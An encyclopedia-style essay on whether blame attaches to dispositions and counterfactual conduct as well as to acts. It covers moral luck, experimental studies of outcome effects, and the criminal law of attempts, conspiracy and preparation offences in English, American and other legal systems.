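# Whether blame attaches to an agent's dispositions as well as its actual acts

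## What blame, acts and dispositions are

Moral philosophers and criminal lawyers both have to settle what people deserve blame for. The everyday answer is their acts. But acts depend heavily on opportunity. Many people with clean records have never faced a serious temptation, and some of them would have given in to one. So philosophers also ask whether a person can be to blame for her dispositions, meaning standing tendencies that appear when the occasion arises, or for what she would have done on occasions that never arose.

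Judith Jarvis Thomson, an American moral philosopher, posed the question in its simplest form in "Morality and Bad Luck" (1989). Hartman retells her case in *Accepting Moral Luck*. Two judges, Judge Actual and Judge Counterfactual, are equally corrupt, and each would freely take a bribe if someone offered one. By chance, a briber approaches only Judge Actual, who takes the money. Judge Counterfactual has a clean record because nobody has offered her a bribe. The question is whether she is also to blame and, if so, for what. Hartman finds two conflicting reactions in ordinary moral thinking. People blame Judge Actual more, but they also believe that nothing outside a person's control can change what she deserves.

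### Blame and bad character

Blame, in the sense used here, is a response to a moral agent for something wrong or bad in what she did, thinks or is like. This excludes the merely causal sense in which a hurricane is to blame for the ruin of a harbour. Philosophers disagree over what kind of response blame is, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Blame* (2014) sorts their theories into four families. Cognitive theories treat blame as a judgement; Michael Zimmerman, for instance, described it as the judgement that there is a debit in someone's moral ledger. On emotional theories, to blame is to feel something like resentment or indignation. Conative theories emphasise desires and intentions. For George Sher, the blamer believes someone acted badly and wants her not to have done so. On functional theories, almost any of these reactions can be blame if it serves the right function,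 which several philosophers take to be moral protest.

The choice of theory affects how blame applies to the judges. If blaming someone means making an entry against them in a moral ledger, we can blame Judge Counterfactual as long as some fact about her is to her discredit. It is harder to see how we could blame her if blame is a form of protest, because it isn't obvious what she has done that anyone could protest against.

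To be blameworthy, or culpable, is to deserve blame, whether or not anyone gives it. A criminal may know that his partner did wrong and feel only admiration for the skill of the job. In *The Case Against Moral Luck*, Enoch and Marmor separate blameworthiness from what they call blame-related reactions, such as punishment and public condemnation. A claim that someone is blameworthy is true or false, but whether to punish her is a practical decision that properly depends on deterrence, the burdens of punishing and the state of the evidence. If nobody could ever learn what Judge Counterfactual would do, nobody would be justified in punishing her for it, but she could still deserve blame.

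Blaming someone also goes beyond thinking badly of her. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart called merely thinking badly of someone "dispraise". He considered it a kind of grading, no different from judging one apple at the supermarket better than another. A referee may write in a letter of recommendation that a young philosopher writes poorly, without blaming him for it. Blame adds the implication that he is responsible for whatever earned him the low grade. Someone who doubts that Judge Counterfactual is to blame can therefore still say that she is a bad judge and that a minister who knew her fully would keep her off the bench. People on every side can accept that much, but they disagree over whether she also deserves blame. The distinction between grading and blame is less sharp than Smart's comparison suggests, since Gary Watson counts one sort of grading as a form of blame. This is the judgement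 that someone has fallen short of a standard of excellence in a way that expresses what she stands for.

### Acts, intentions and dispositions

An act that matters for blame is more than a bodily movement. Anjum, Lie and Mumford, in *Dispositions and Ethics*, describe an agent as someone who deliberately and freely uses her causal powers to bring about an effect. A man whose leg kicks out in a spasm may hurt a bystander, but he has not acted. Omissions usually count as well as acts. Someone who stands by a lake while a man drowns, with a float in easy reach, can be blamed for not throwing it.

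An intention is an aim or plan that a person has settled on, whether she is carrying it out now or means to later. An act can have consequences that the person did not intend, as when a smoker throws away a cigarette and starts a fire. A person can also intend an act and never perform it, as when a would-be killer arrives to find that someone else has already killed the victim.

Judge Counterfactual has not taken a bribe or tried to, and as far as the story goes, she has never intended to. She may never even have thought about bribery. That leaves something about how she is, which can be described in two ways. One is to say that she has a disposition, a standing property that shows itself in certain behaviour under certain conditions. Fragility, for example, shows itself in breaking when something strikes the fragile thing, though a glass can be fragile for a century and never break. The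 other is to state a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened had things been different. In this case, the claim is that if a briber had come to Judge Counterfactual, she would have taken the money.

It is tempting to treat these as one fact in two wordings. The simple analysis of dispositions does exactly that:

*x is disposed to do A in circumstances C if and only if x would do A were C to occur.*

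The analysis is attractive because it replaces a hidden property with something people can test, for example by striking the glass. But few metaphysicians still accept it in this simple form, because of two kinds of counterexample.

A *mask* stops a disposition from showing without removing it. A glass packed tightly in padding is still fragile, but the counterfactual that it would break if struck is false. Similarly, a judge just as corrupt as Thomson's two, but whose clerk sits in on every meeting, would refuse a bribe out of fear of the clerk and still be corrupt.

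In a *fink* case, the condition that would trigger a disposition also creates or removes it. C. B. Martin, the philosopher who introduced the idea, imagined a dead wire attached to a device that makes it live the instant a conductor touches it. Current would flow if a conductor touched the wire, but until then the wire is dead. A reversed device would cut the power on contact, so a live wire would carry no current to anything that touched it. People could be like this in both directions. The sight of a very large sum might instantly produce in an honest judge a greed she has never had. She would take the bribe, although she is not corrupt before someone offers it. A corrupt judge who has hoped for an offer for years might be shamed into honesty the moment a real envelope arrived, so she would refuse the bribe even though she is corrupt today.

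The obvious repair, adding "provided nothing interferes" to the analysis, requires spelling out what counts as interference. No list looks likely to be complete, and if the phrase covers whatever would stop x from doing A, the analysis reduces to the claim that x would do A unless x wouldn't. Anjum and colleagues accept the possibility of interference instead of trying to exclude it. A match tends to light when someone strikes it, but high humidity can prevent that, and no power in nature guarantees its result. The result is still more than a bare possibility, since a fragile thing that falls has a connection with breaking that it does not have with catching fire. They therefore take a disposition to be a tendency, which is stronger than mere possibility and weaker than necessity. If they are right, "she is corrupt" never strictly entails "she would have taken it".

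The gap between traits and counterfactuals matters for blame because a counterfactual can be true of someone who lacks the trait it suggests. Hartman imagines Charles, who enjoys gambling and has never been reckless about it. His self-worth depends on his job. If he lost it, he would head for the nearest casino and freely bet away his life savings, quite out of character. Thomson's case cannot separate the trait from the counterfactual, because her judges have corrupt characters and would also take the bribe. Someone who feels sure that Judge Counterfactual is to blame may still not know whether her character or the counterfactual makes her blameworthy.

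### Control and luck

The pressure to treat the two judges alike comes from an idea about control, which philosophers state in two forms. In the wording of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004), lightly recast, they are:

- The control principle: people are morally assessable only to the extent that what others assess them for depends on factors under their control.
- The comparative control principle: nobody should assess two people differently if the only other differences between them are due to factors beyond their control.

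Ordinary cases suggest that people tend not to blame someone for a movement she couldn't control or for bad luck. If a woman treads on someone's toes because a third person pushed her, the urge to blame her goes away. If two drivers take every precaution and one of them hits and kills a dog that runs into the road, few people would think worse of that driver than of the other.

The encyclopedia calls the comparative principle a corollary of the control principle, but Hanna (2012), in *Moral Luck Defended*, denies that it follows. Judge Actual could have refused the bribe, so taking it was under her control, and the control principle alone seems to allow people to blame her for it. The comparative principle requires only that she and her colleague be blamed equally, because chance decided which of them received an offer. People could satisfy it by blaming both judges severely or by blaming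 neither.

In this debate, luck means lack of control, not improbability. The sunrise is a matter of luck in this sense, although nobody would ordinarily call it lucky. Moral luck occurs when factors beyond a person's control affect the moral assessment she deserves. Thomas Nagel and Bernard Williams opened the modern debate in 1976. Nagel distinguished four kinds of luck, though most of the names for them came from other philosophers, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* records.

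Resultant luck is luck in how an act turns out. For example, two people shoot at their victims with the same intention, but one misses because the victim trips. Circumstantial luck is luck in the situations and temptations a person meets. Nagel compares a man who behaved badly in Nazi Germany with one who would have done the same if his employer had not moved him to Argentina before the war. Constitutive luck is luck in the traits and dispositions a person has, such as cowardice they never chose. Causal luck is luck in how earlier events determine what a person is and does, which raises the problem of free will. Some philosophers think causal luck is redundant, since constitutive luck already covers what people are and circumstantial luck covers what happens to them.

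Nagel worried that there is no good place to stop when excluding luck from moral judgements. Someone who wants to exclude luck in results can judge people by their intentions instead of by outcomes. But circumstances shape intentions, so she turns to what people would have intended in other situations. That depends on their traits, and luck had a large part in those too. Nagel wrote that the area of genuine agency seems to shrink "to an extensionless point". Thomson's case involves only luck in circumstances, since her judges have the same character but face different situations.

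### Ground and evidence

The *ground* of a person's blameworthiness is what makes her blameworthy, and *evidence* of it is what shows other people that she is. A burglar's fingerprints are evidence against him but not a ground, since he isn't blamed for leaving them. It is less clear whether an act is a ground or only evidence. Perhaps Judge Actual is to blame for taking the bribe, or perhaps taking it only reveals something that was already to her discredit and that her colleague shares.

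According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Norvin Richards held that people deserve to be judged for what they would have done, and that what they actually do is often the strongest evidence of that. Other people may therefore have no right to treat the emigrant in Argentina as they treat the collaborator, even though both men deserve the same. Enoch and Marmor illustrate the point with Green and White, who are each independently determined to kill Orange. Green kills Orange first. When he tells White that White is just as bad, White can answer that perhaps he is, but nobody will ever know for sure.

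Thomson's case is supposed to remove this doubt by stipulating that Judge Counterfactual would take the bribe. If Judge Actual still seems more to blame, her act looks like a ground for blame. It is hard to be confident, though, that anyone reacts only to what the story stipulates. In life nobody knows such a thing about an untested person, and readers may well go on giving Judge Counterfactual the benefit of the doubt even when told not to.

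There are four main views of what grounds blame. The narrowest is that people are fundamentally to blame only for their acts and omissions. On this view, Judge Actual is to blame for taking the bribe and Judge Counterfactual is not, however bad her character. Hartman calls this the Asymmetry View because its holders let luck in circumstances affect blame but not luck in results. He reports that it is the most popular response to the problem of moral luck.

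Another answer, which philosophers associate with David Hume, is that people are to blame for an act because it expresses a lasting disposition. On this view, Judge Actual is to blame because taking the bribe expressed her corruption. Someone without that trait who did the same thing would deserve less blame, or none.

On the remaining two views, blame does not require the act. On what Hartman calls the Character View, people are fundamentally to blame for their traits alone, so the judges are equally to blame whether or not anyone offers them a bribe. The counterfactual view also holds them equally to blame, but it blames Judge Counterfactual because she would freely have taken the bribe. In *Against Luck-Free Moral Responsibility*, Hartman stresses that this is not just an assessment of character, because Zimmerman, who defends the view, allows that an act a person would have performed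 out of character can count against her. The two views differ on Charles. On the counterfactual view, he is as much to blame as a man who actually gambled away his savings, while on the Character View he is to blame at most for staking so much of his self-worth on a job.

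## Criminal attempts: blame when the harm does not happen

Courts commonly punish murder more heavily than attempted murder, even when only chance saved the victim. In *The Punishment That Leaves Something to Chance*, David Lewis illustrates this oddity with two men, Dee and Dum, who each shoot at an enemy out of malice and without excuse. They try equally hard to kill. Suppose one bullet hits and the other misses. The man who missed did everything the killer did, so his crime lacks only the harm. If he is just as much to blame as the killer, a person can deserve a murderer's blame even though nobody died. This raises the question of how much more of the crime could be missing before the person deserves less blame.

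### Whether a death adds to the killer's blame

H. L. A. Hart, an Oxford legal philosopher, asked why a criminal should be punished less because, by accident, no harm occurred, when he may be "equally dangerous and equally wicked". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the question as the classic challenge to lighter sentences for failure. Missing a shot normally changes neither how dangerous a man is, which depends on what he is likely to do next, nor how wicked he is, which bears on what he deserves now.

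One answer is that the killer is responsible for a death and the other man is not. Michael Zimmerman accepts this but denies that it affects how much blame each deserves. He separates the *scope* of a person's responsibility, which is how many things she is responsible for, from its *degree*, which is how blameworthy she is. The killer's responsibility has wider scope because it includes the death as well as the shot, but Zimmerman holds that its degree is the same. Some cases support this view. If a murderer's bullet also breaks a lamp, he is responsible for one more thing, but hardly anyone would think him noticeably worse for it. However, the distinction allows for equal blame without establishing it. Someone who thinks the killer is worse can reply that a death adds a great deal to the degree of blame even though a broken lamp adds almost nothing.

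David Enoch compares judging a moral choice to judging a basketball coach's choice of who takes the last shot of a tied game. Whether she chose rationally depends on what she knew about her players, and a miss doesn't make the choice foolish. Enoch thinks people have reason to assess moral choices in the same way, because how someone handled risk predicts her future conduct better than the outcome does.

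Matthew Talbert uses disputes about causation to argue that outcomes don't affect blame. Suppose two assassins shoot the same victim. In one version either bullet alone would have killed him, and in the other it took both. Theories of causation disagree about which version gives each assassin the larger share in the death, but nobody should need to settle that dispute to know how blameworthy the assassins are. Talbert infers that the size of a person's causal contribution doesn't affect her degree of blame, and from this that the outcome doesn't either. The last step is open to doubt, because someone could hold that having killed a person affects blame while denying that the effect depends on the size of one's share in the death.

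Michael Moore, an American theorist of criminal law, reasons in the opposite direction, from ordinary feelings to what people deserve. People resent those who do harm more than those who only try to, and they feel guiltier about harm they caused than about harm they nearly caused. Moore argues that the best explanation is that causing harm really does make people more blameworthy. He also denies that a successful killer owes his guilt to luck in the everyday sense. A hurricane-force gust that carries a bullet off course is a freak event, but when the bullet flies straight through ordinary air, the gunman gets what he aimed at, and most people would say he controlled the killing even though he didn't control the wind. Moore seems right about how people ordinarily talk about luck and control, but the difference between the two gunmen is still the gust, which neither of them controlled.

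Michael Otsuka proposes replacing the control principle with a weaker one, on which a person is blameworthy only if she had enough control to have been entirely blameless. A careful driver who kills a dog by sheer bad luck is not to blame, but a reckless driver could have avoided all blame by slowing down. Since the reckless driver chose to take the risk, Otsuka argues, he can be more to blame if it turns out badly, and the owner of a dog he kills can reasonably resent him more than the owner of a dog that escapes would. The same reasoning applies to gunmen, who could have avoided all blame by not shooting. Defenders of equal blame can answer with Zimmerman's distinction that the dead dog's owner has more to resent the driver *for*, which need not make the driver worse. Moore's and Otsuka's arguments both rely on how people react to harm.

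### Judging one case and comparing two

Kneer and Machery, in *No luck for moral luck* (2019), tested this with Americans recruited online. In their first story, a mother, Anna, leaves her two-year-old son standing beside a full bath while she answers the telephone. She returns five minutes later to find him drowned. Beth does the same, but her son is still standing by the bath when she returns. Participants rated on seven-point scales how wrong and impermissible it was to leave the boy, how blameworthy the mother was and how much punishment she deserved.

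In one experiment, each of 196 people read about only one of the mothers. Those who read about Anna were harsher, by 0.39 standard deviations for blame, which is fairly small, and by 0.79 for punishment. Other participants read both stories and either rated both women or said how far they agreed that the two were equal. Kneer and Machery repeated the work with a story about a toymaker who buys paint from a supplier with a history of lead contamination and doesn't test it. In one ending three children die of lead poisoning, and in the other the paint turns out to be safe. The table gives the share of people who treated the lucky and the unlucky person alike.

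| Comparison | People | Wrongness | Blame | Permissibility | Punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bath: rated both mothers | 95 | 89% | 87% | 96% | 64% |
| Bath: agreed that the mothers were equal | 89 | 87% | 87% | 82% | 52% |
| Toymaker: rated both men | 320 | 89% | 83% | 90% | 55% |

Most people who can see both cases don't think the death adds to the blame. A further experiment, in which 566 people each read one bath story, suggests why those who see only one case are harsher after a death. Readers of the drowning put the chance of an accident at 59% on average, against 47% among readers of the harmless version. They also agreed more strongly that the mother should have seen a high risk, though not that she did see one. In a similar test of the toymaker story, the outcome had no significant effect on judgments of wrongness or blame once Kneer and Machery accounted for perceived risk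 and negligence. People seem to treat a death as a sign that the risk was high all along and to blame the person for missing it. Kneer and Skoczeń's *Outcome Effects, Moral Luck and the Hindsight Bias* (2023) reports ten later experiments with 2,043 participants, in which bad outcomes again raised judgments of probability, negligence and culpability.

These results weaken Moore's argument because they offer another explanation for the feelings he relies on. They don't settle the matter for attempts, though, because Anna and the toymaker were careless but meant no harm. If two gunmen both intend to kill, a reader can't infer carelessness from the death. She might infer instead that the man who succeeded was more determined, but the experiments didn't test that. People may also endorse equality on a questionnaire and still feel differently about a real killer. Judges and juries are normally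 like the people who read only one story, since they don't see the same crime with a luckier ending.

### Lewis's lottery

Throughout these experiments, people judged punishment differently from blame. Between a third and a half of those who compared the two cases did not think the agents deserved the same punishment, although most of them thought the blame was equal. Combining equal blame with unequal punishment looks inconsistent if punishment should follow desert, but Lewis looked for a way to defend it.

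Pomona College's *Philosophy of Law Fall 2020*, a set of course notes, outlines his argument in two steps. The first is that it would be fair to set convicted criminals' sentences by lottery, and the second is that courts already do this without calling it a lottery. Anyone who attempts a murder enters the lottery, and whether the bullet hits determines the sentence. On this view, the law has treated Dee and Dum alike because they faced the same lottery, even though one of them goes to prison for much longer.

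Some invented figures show how this works. Suppose the sentence is 30 years for murder and 10 for attempted murder, and that a shot has probability *p* of killing. The expected sentence at the moment of firing is then

30*p* + 10(1 − *p*) = 10 + 20*p* years.

If Dee and Dum each have an even chance of killing, both face an expected 20 years. A marksman with a 90% chance faces an expected 28 years, and a hopeless shot with a 10% chance faces 12. The expected penalty therefore rises with the danger to the victim. But the hopeless shot may be just as malicious as the marksman, and the lottery gives him better odds only because he is less likely to kill. For someone who fires an unloaded gun that he thinks is loaded, *p* is zero, so he can't lose the lottery.

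Pomona College's *Punishment lottery* records a more basic objection from students. A retributivist, who thinks the purpose of punishment is to give people what they deserve, could not accept different punishments for people who deserve the same. Lewis's answer is that they do get the same thing, namely the risk. The students replied that one offender still loses. Drawing lots is easiest to defend when a burden can't be shared, as when an army needs only some of the men who are fit to serve, but a court could give Dee and Dum 20 years each. Lewis was only partly convinced by the lottery argument, and it leaves Dee and Dum equally to blame. At most, it shows that unequal sentences are no evidence that the law's makers thought the blame was unequal.

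### Three shooters

Hartman defends the stronger claim that harm increases blame. He argues against the Asymmetry View, according to which there is moral luck in circumstances but not in results. Moore argued against this view that "luck is luck", so anyone who accepts moral luck in one place must accept it everywhere. Hartman thinks this merely restates what the view's defenders deny, and he offers an analogy instead.

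Three assassins accept contracts, make careful plans and take aim. Sneezy would have fired, but a sneezing fit stops her. Off-Target fires, but a bird flies into the path of the bullet. Bullseye fires and kills. Sneezy and Off-Target differ through luck in their circumstances, and Off-Target and Bullseye differ through luck in results. Hartman finds the two pairs alike in three ways. The members of each pair match as agents, because Sneezy would have done what Off-Target did and Bullseye actually did it. All three have almost the same intentions and beliefs. In each pair, the worse event (the shot or the death) depended on somebody's voluntary choice. Someone who holds the Asymmetry View should agree that Off-Target is more to blame than Sneezy, since only Off-Target made the attempt. Hartman argues that if a sneeze can make that difference, a bird probably can too, and so Bullseye is probably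 the most blameworthy of the three.

Dana Nelkin objected to the starting point. Luck in circumstances might affect blame in some cases but not in this one, and plenty of people will think that Sneezy is just as bad as Off-Target. The clearest examples of its affecting blame are cases like Nagel's German emigrant, who would have collaborated had he stayed at home. But the emigrant never intended anything wicked, so he is a poor parallel for assassins who share a plan. Nyman (2021), in *The parallelism argument and the problem of moral luck*, develops a case of this kind. An employer moves a woman called Dana from Germany to Argentina in 1930, where she lives an exemplary life. Emma and Fiona stay and become collaborators, and each shoots at an escaped prisoner for fun. A bird stops Emma's bullet, but Fiona's kills. Had Dana stayed, she would have fired as Emma did. The claim that Emma is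 worse than Dana is much more plausible than the claim that Off-Target is worse than Sneezy. But Dana's state of mind has nothing in common with Emma's, so most of the analogy is lost.

Nyman also argues that the original analogy fails even if Off-Target is worse than Sneezy. The natural explanation is that Off-Target is worse because she pulled the trigger, but that can't explain why Bullseye would be worse than Off-Target, since both pulled it. The same holds if people are to blame only for their acts of will, as Andrew Khoury thinks. He imagines an assassin who wills himself to pull a trigger without knowing that he is now a brain in a vat, with no finger. Off-Target and Bullseye both willed themselves to pull the trigger, and Sneezy never got that far. The difference between Sneezy and Off-Target also isn't only luck, because Off-Target chose to take the chance she was lucky to get, whereas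 only the bird separates her from Bullseye.

Hartman considered a similar objection, that people who freely do the same thing must be equally to blame, and replied that this assumes what he is arguing against. Nyman avoids that reply by not relying on the principle. Nyman needs only a plausible explanation of why Off-Target is worse than Sneezy, and that explanation doesn't apply to the second pair. This seems to defeat the analogy, though, as Nyman accepts, Bullseye might still be worse for some other reason.

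Nelkin's objection has a further consequence for anyone who feels that Sneezy is as bad as the other two. Sneezy never fired, so they must hold that neither the harm nor the last step of the crime makes a person worse. She did intend to kill and did a good deal to carry out that intention, and lawyers have had to decide whether that is enough for a criminal attempt.

### How close an attempt must come

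The main source of English law on attempts is the Criminal Attempts Act 1981. Under section 1, a person is guilty of an attempt if, with intent to commit an offence, he does an act that is "more than merely preparatory" to committing it. Prosecutors must therefore prove both the intent and the act.

The mental element for an attempt can be stricter than for the completed crime. In England a man commits murder if he means only to cause serious injury and his victim dies. If the victim lives, he is guilty of attempted murder only if he meant to kill. The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a pattern for state legislatures, is slightly wider. Section 5.01 also allows a conviction when someone believes the result will follow, as when a man plants a bomb on an aeroplane for the insurance money and knows the passengers will die. Carelessness is not enough in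 either system. Beth, who left her son by the bath, attempted nothing, so the Kneer and Machery experiments concern people whom the law of attempts doesn't cover.

Courts and legislators have tried several tests for the conduct an attempt requires. The oldest and narrowest is the last-act test, which English judges used in *R v Eagleton* (1855). It requires the accused to have done the last thing that depended on him. Under this test, Off-Target is guilty and Sneezy is not. Its drawback is that police would have to wait until the gun went off, and a poisoner who planned to kill with ten small doses would not be guilty of an attempt until he gave the tenth.

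Under proximity tests, an act can be an attempt even if some steps remain, provided the accused came close enough to completing the crime. American judges have often used Oliver Wendell Holmes's phrase "dangerous proximity to success". *People v. Rizzo*, which the New York Court of Appeals decided in 1927, shows how demanding this requirement can be. Four men, two of them armed, drove around New York looking for Charles Rao, who they believed would be carrying a payroll of about $1,200. Police officers had been following them, and arrested them when Rizzo jumped out of the car and ran into a building. Rao wasn't there. The court overturned Rizzo's conviction for attempted robbery because the men had not found Rao and so were not close enough to robbing him, although it had little doubt that they intended to.

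The English test, "more than merely preparatory", is meant to draw the line between early planning and the last act. Sneezy would be guilty under it. In *R v Jones* (1990), a man climbed into a rival's car and pointed a loaded shotgun at him. The Court of Appeal upheld his conviction for attempted murder, although he still had to release the safety catch, put his finger on the trigger and pull it. In *R v Geddes* (1996), a teacher found Geddes in the boys' lavatories of a school where he had no business to be. Geddes ran off, leaving a rucksack that contained a large kitchen knife, rope and masking tape. The Court of Appeal quashed his conviction for attempting to imprison a child. The judges thought there was little doubt about his intention, but he had not spoken to or approached any pupil. They held that he had only equipped himself and got into position, and had not yet tried to commit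 the offence.

Under the Model Penal Code, a jury could convict both Rizzo and Geddes, so both cases would probably come out differently. The accused must take a "substantial step" in a course of conduct planned to end in the crime, and the step must strongly corroborate his purpose. The drafters wanted courts to focus more on what a person had already done than on what remained. Their examples of steps that can be enough include searching for the intended victim, as Rizzo was doing. Other examples are unlawfully entering the place where the crime is to happen and having materials for the crime near the scene when they serve no lawful purpose there. Geddes had arguably done both.

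These results do not measure blame. No judge in *Geddes* suggested that he was morally innocent, and his intentions would have been no worse in a state that had adopted the Code. A narrow test leaves people time to turn back and protects those whose behaviour only looks suspicious, while a wide one lets the police step in early. Legislators can disagree about how to balance these aims and still agree about what Geddes deserved. The tests for offences that come earlier than attempts, such as conspiracy, are unreliable guides to blame for the same reason.

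### Impossible attempts and changes of mind

Some attempts could never have succeeded. *Criminal Attempts* (Yaffe, 2014) discusses *United States v. Crow*, in which Crow tried to persuade someone calling herself "StephieFL" to send him sexually explicit photographs. "StephieFL" claimed to be thirteen but was actually an adult police officer. Crow argued that the completed crime required a real child and that an attempt must too. The court rejected the argument without explaining why.

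English judges took some time to reach the same position. In 1985 the House of Lords held that a woman who bought a video recorder in the mistaken belief that it was stolen had not attempted to handle stolen goods. A year later, in *R v Shivpuri*, it overruled that decision. Shivpuri thought he was carrying illegal drugs, but the substance was snuff or some similar harmless plant matter. The Lords upheld his conviction for an attempt because under the 1981 Act a person can be guilty on the facts as he believes them to be. But someone who brings foreign banknotes through customs in the false belief that this is a crime has attempted no offence that exists, so imprisoning him would punish only his willingness to break the law.

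Yaffe, a philosopher and law professor at Yale, suggests a rule for the facts that a completed crime requires, such as the victim's age. A person can be guilty of an attempt when those facts are absent if he believed in them or intended them, but not if he was only reckless about them. Crow believed that he was writing to a child, so on this rule he is guilty. A man who didn't care how old his correspondents were, and was in fact writing to an adult, would not be. The rule is attractive because only Crow's plan included a child. But a person who is utterly indifferent to whether he exploits children still deserves considerable blame, so someone can be blameworthy without being guilty of an attempt.

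An abandoned attempt presents the reverse problem, because success may have been possible until the person stopped. George Taylor forced his way into a stranger's home in New York and threatened to rape her at knifepoint. She persuaded him that he could be her boyfriend and need not use force. He stopped, took off his surgical gloves and later went out with her to buy a bottle, and she slipped back inside and locked the door. New York had adopted the Model Penal Code's defence of renunciation, under which someone who gives up an attempt escapes liability if the change of mind was voluntary and complete. It is not voluntary if the person gives up because he has become more likely to be caught, and it is not complete if he has merely put the crime off. The court said that Taylor's change of mind was voluntary but not complete. Yaffe points out that this can't be right as stated, since there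 was no sign that Taylor planned to come back and rape her later; he seems to have believed that he no longer needed to.

Yaffe thinks courts should never treat abandonment as a full defence. Taylor had already tried to commit rape when he stopped, and stopping doesn't change that, though it can sometimes justify a lighter sentence. English law is broadly similar, since a person who has gone beyond preparation can't undo the offence by changing their mind. In Germany, by contrast, someone who voluntarily gives up an attempt, or prevents its completion, isn't punished for that attempt. The German rule gives someone who is halfway through a crime a good reason to stop, whether or not it is right about blame for the attempt.

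The same systems differ over how heavily to punish those who don't stop. The Model Penal Code largely follows the argument in Hart's question. Under section 5.05, an attempt is normally graded the same as the offence attempted, but an attempt at one of the gravest felonies, such as murder, is graded one level lower. French law sets the same maximum penalty for an attempt as for the completed offence, while German courts may reduce the penalty for an attempt. In England the maximum is usually the same, but a murderer must receive a life sentence and an attempted murderer need not. Even where the maximums are equal, judges can take the absence of harm into account when they choose a sentence below the maximum.

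### What the crime of attempt punishes

Theorists have traditionally divided into subjectivists and objectivists. Subjectivists think attempts deserve punishment because of the mental states behind them. Even if the conduct was harmless, the person had resolved to commit a crime and was acting on that resolution. Subjectivists can easily explain why Crow and Shivpuri were guilty. They have more trouble explaining why it isn't tyrannical to punish people for what amounts to a thought, and why the person must have done anything beyond what was needed to prove the intention.

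Objectivists hold that the conduct itself must be wrong, perhaps because it endangered someone or came close to harming them. The British philosopher Antony Duff gave this position its most developed form in a 1996 book on attempts. He argues that a criminal attempt is typically an attack on a legally protected interest, such as someone's life or property. Intention is part of what makes conduct an attack, but the conduct must also engage with the world. A man who fires at his enemy and misses has attacked him, whereas a man who sticks pins in a wax doll, hoping to kill, has only wished his enemy dead. Duff can also explain why success matters to punishment. A failed attacker has reason to feel relief that his victim is alive, and punishing him as if he had succeeded would misrepresent what he did. This fits ordinary feeling well, though a subjectivist can reply that relief about the victim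 is no credit to the attacker.

Yaffe thinks both camps have overlooked the obvious fact that to attempt something is to try to do it. If a father tells his daughter not to jump on the sofa and catches her running toward it, she can't excuse herself by saying he never forbade her to *try*. Yaffe calls the legal version of this the Transfer Principle: if it is legitimate to criminalize some conduct, it is also legitimate to criminalize trying to engage in it. Applying the principle requires an account of trying, which must involve more than doing something that would have been the crime had it succeeded. Suppose a man reaches for a stranger's suitcase that looks exactly like his own and has his name tag on it. If he succeeded, he would walk off with someone else's property, but he isn't trying to steal.

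On Yaffe's account, a person tries to commit a crime when an intention guides her conduct and commits her to every condition involved in success. The man at the luggage carousel is not committed to the suitcase being someone else's. The account also covers some people who leave the act to others. Ronald Decker paid $5,000 to an undercover officer posing as a hitman to kill his sister. Yaffe argues that asking someone else to bring about a result, such as a death, can be an attempt, but asking someone to perform an act that is itself an element of the crime cannot.

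In an earlier book, Yaffe connected trying with a counterfactual. Put roughly, if a person is trying to do something, then the following is true of her:

*If she had the ability and the opportunity to do it, did not change her mind and did not slip up in carrying out her intention, she would do it.*

This has the same form as the simple analysis of dispositions and the same difficulty about interference, but the exceptions are fairly specific. Sneezy lacked the ability to fire during her fit, Rizzo's gang never got the opportunity, and Taylor changed his mind. In each case we can still ask whether the person would have finished the crime without that obstacle.

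Judge Counterfactual is puzzling because punishing her would mean punishing her for what she would have done. Yaffe's view also relies on what a person would have done, but only on how she would carry out a decision she has already made. The clause about not changing her mind makes sense only if she has made such a decision, and Judge Counterfactual has not. To say that she would take a bribe is to predict that she would first form the intention to take one, and no such intention guides anything she is doing now. Sneezy's intention could fairly be called a disposition too, since it shows itself in firing when she gets the chance. But she adopted it as a plan and was acting on it, whereas the judge may never have acted on her corrupt character or even noticed it.

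Duff's account gives even less basis for blaming dispositions, because a corrupt temperament isn't an attack on anyone. Subjectivists come closest to blaming them. The Model Penal Code's drafters defended their broad test partly as a way of dealing with dangerous people. If danger were the whole ground for punishment, the substantial step would only be evidence of what someone is like, and a reliable psychological test would serve as well. But the drafters required a criminal purpose and conduct that advanced it, so nobody could convict Judge Counterfactual under their rules, however certain it was that she would take the money.

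## Preparation, conspiracy and conditional intentions

The law of attempt leaves out many people who have decided on a crime but are still preparing for it. Geddes, who went into a school lavatory with a rope and a knife, was one of them. Legislators have filled much of this gap with offences that people can complete before they reach the stage of an attempt, by asking someone to commit a crime, agreeing to commit one, possessing something for use in one, or preparing for one. These offences usually require less conduct than an attempt, so more of the case against the accused depends on what he meant to do next.

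### Four offences that come before an attempt

*Solicitation* is asking, urging or hiring someone to commit a crime, intending that they commit it. The conduct is the request, and the offence is complete even if the other person refuses. In England, the Serious Crime Act 2007 replaced the old offence of incitement with offences of encouraging or assisting crime. Punishing someone at this stage rests on a prediction that he will not call the crime off and that the person he asks will agree to it and carry it out. In Ronald Decker's case, the second part of the prediction was false from the start, because his supposed hitman was a police officer.

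*Conspiracy* is an agreement between two or more people to commit a crime. In England the agreement is the only conduct that prosecutors need to prove. Many American statutes, including the general federal one, also require an overt act, which is a step by one of the conspirators towards their goal and can be as innocent as a telephone call. The prediction here is that people who agree on a crime will keep to the agreement. It is probably more reliable than a prediction about someone planning alone, because a conspirator who wants to back out has to face the others, and they may go ahead without him.

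The conduct in a *possession offence* is knowingly having something. Some of these offences also require a purpose, such as possessing drugs with intent to distribute them. Section 57 of the Terrorism Act 2000, which the Crown Prosecution Service lists as a terrorism offence, requires only that someone has an article in circumstances that raise a reasonable suspicion of a terrorist purpose. The accused can answer with evidence that he had no such purpose. An outright ban on owning hand grenades requires no proof of purpose. It rests on a prediction about what owners in general might do, so a collector who would never use one is as guilty of the offence as a bomber, and his conviction is little evidence of how much blame he deserves.

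*Preparation offences* can reach furthest back. The main British example is section 5 of the *Terrorism Act 2006*. According to Lowe, in *Preparation of Terrorist Acts, Section 5 Terrorism Act 2006*, the Act's drafters were responding to the attacks on London in July 2005. The offence has two elements:

- Intention: the accused intends to commit acts of terrorism, or to assist someone else to commit them.
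- Conduct: he engages in "any conduct in preparation for giving effect to his intention".

It makes no difference whether he has one particular act in mind, a certain kind of act, or terrorism in general. The maximum sentence is life imprisonment.

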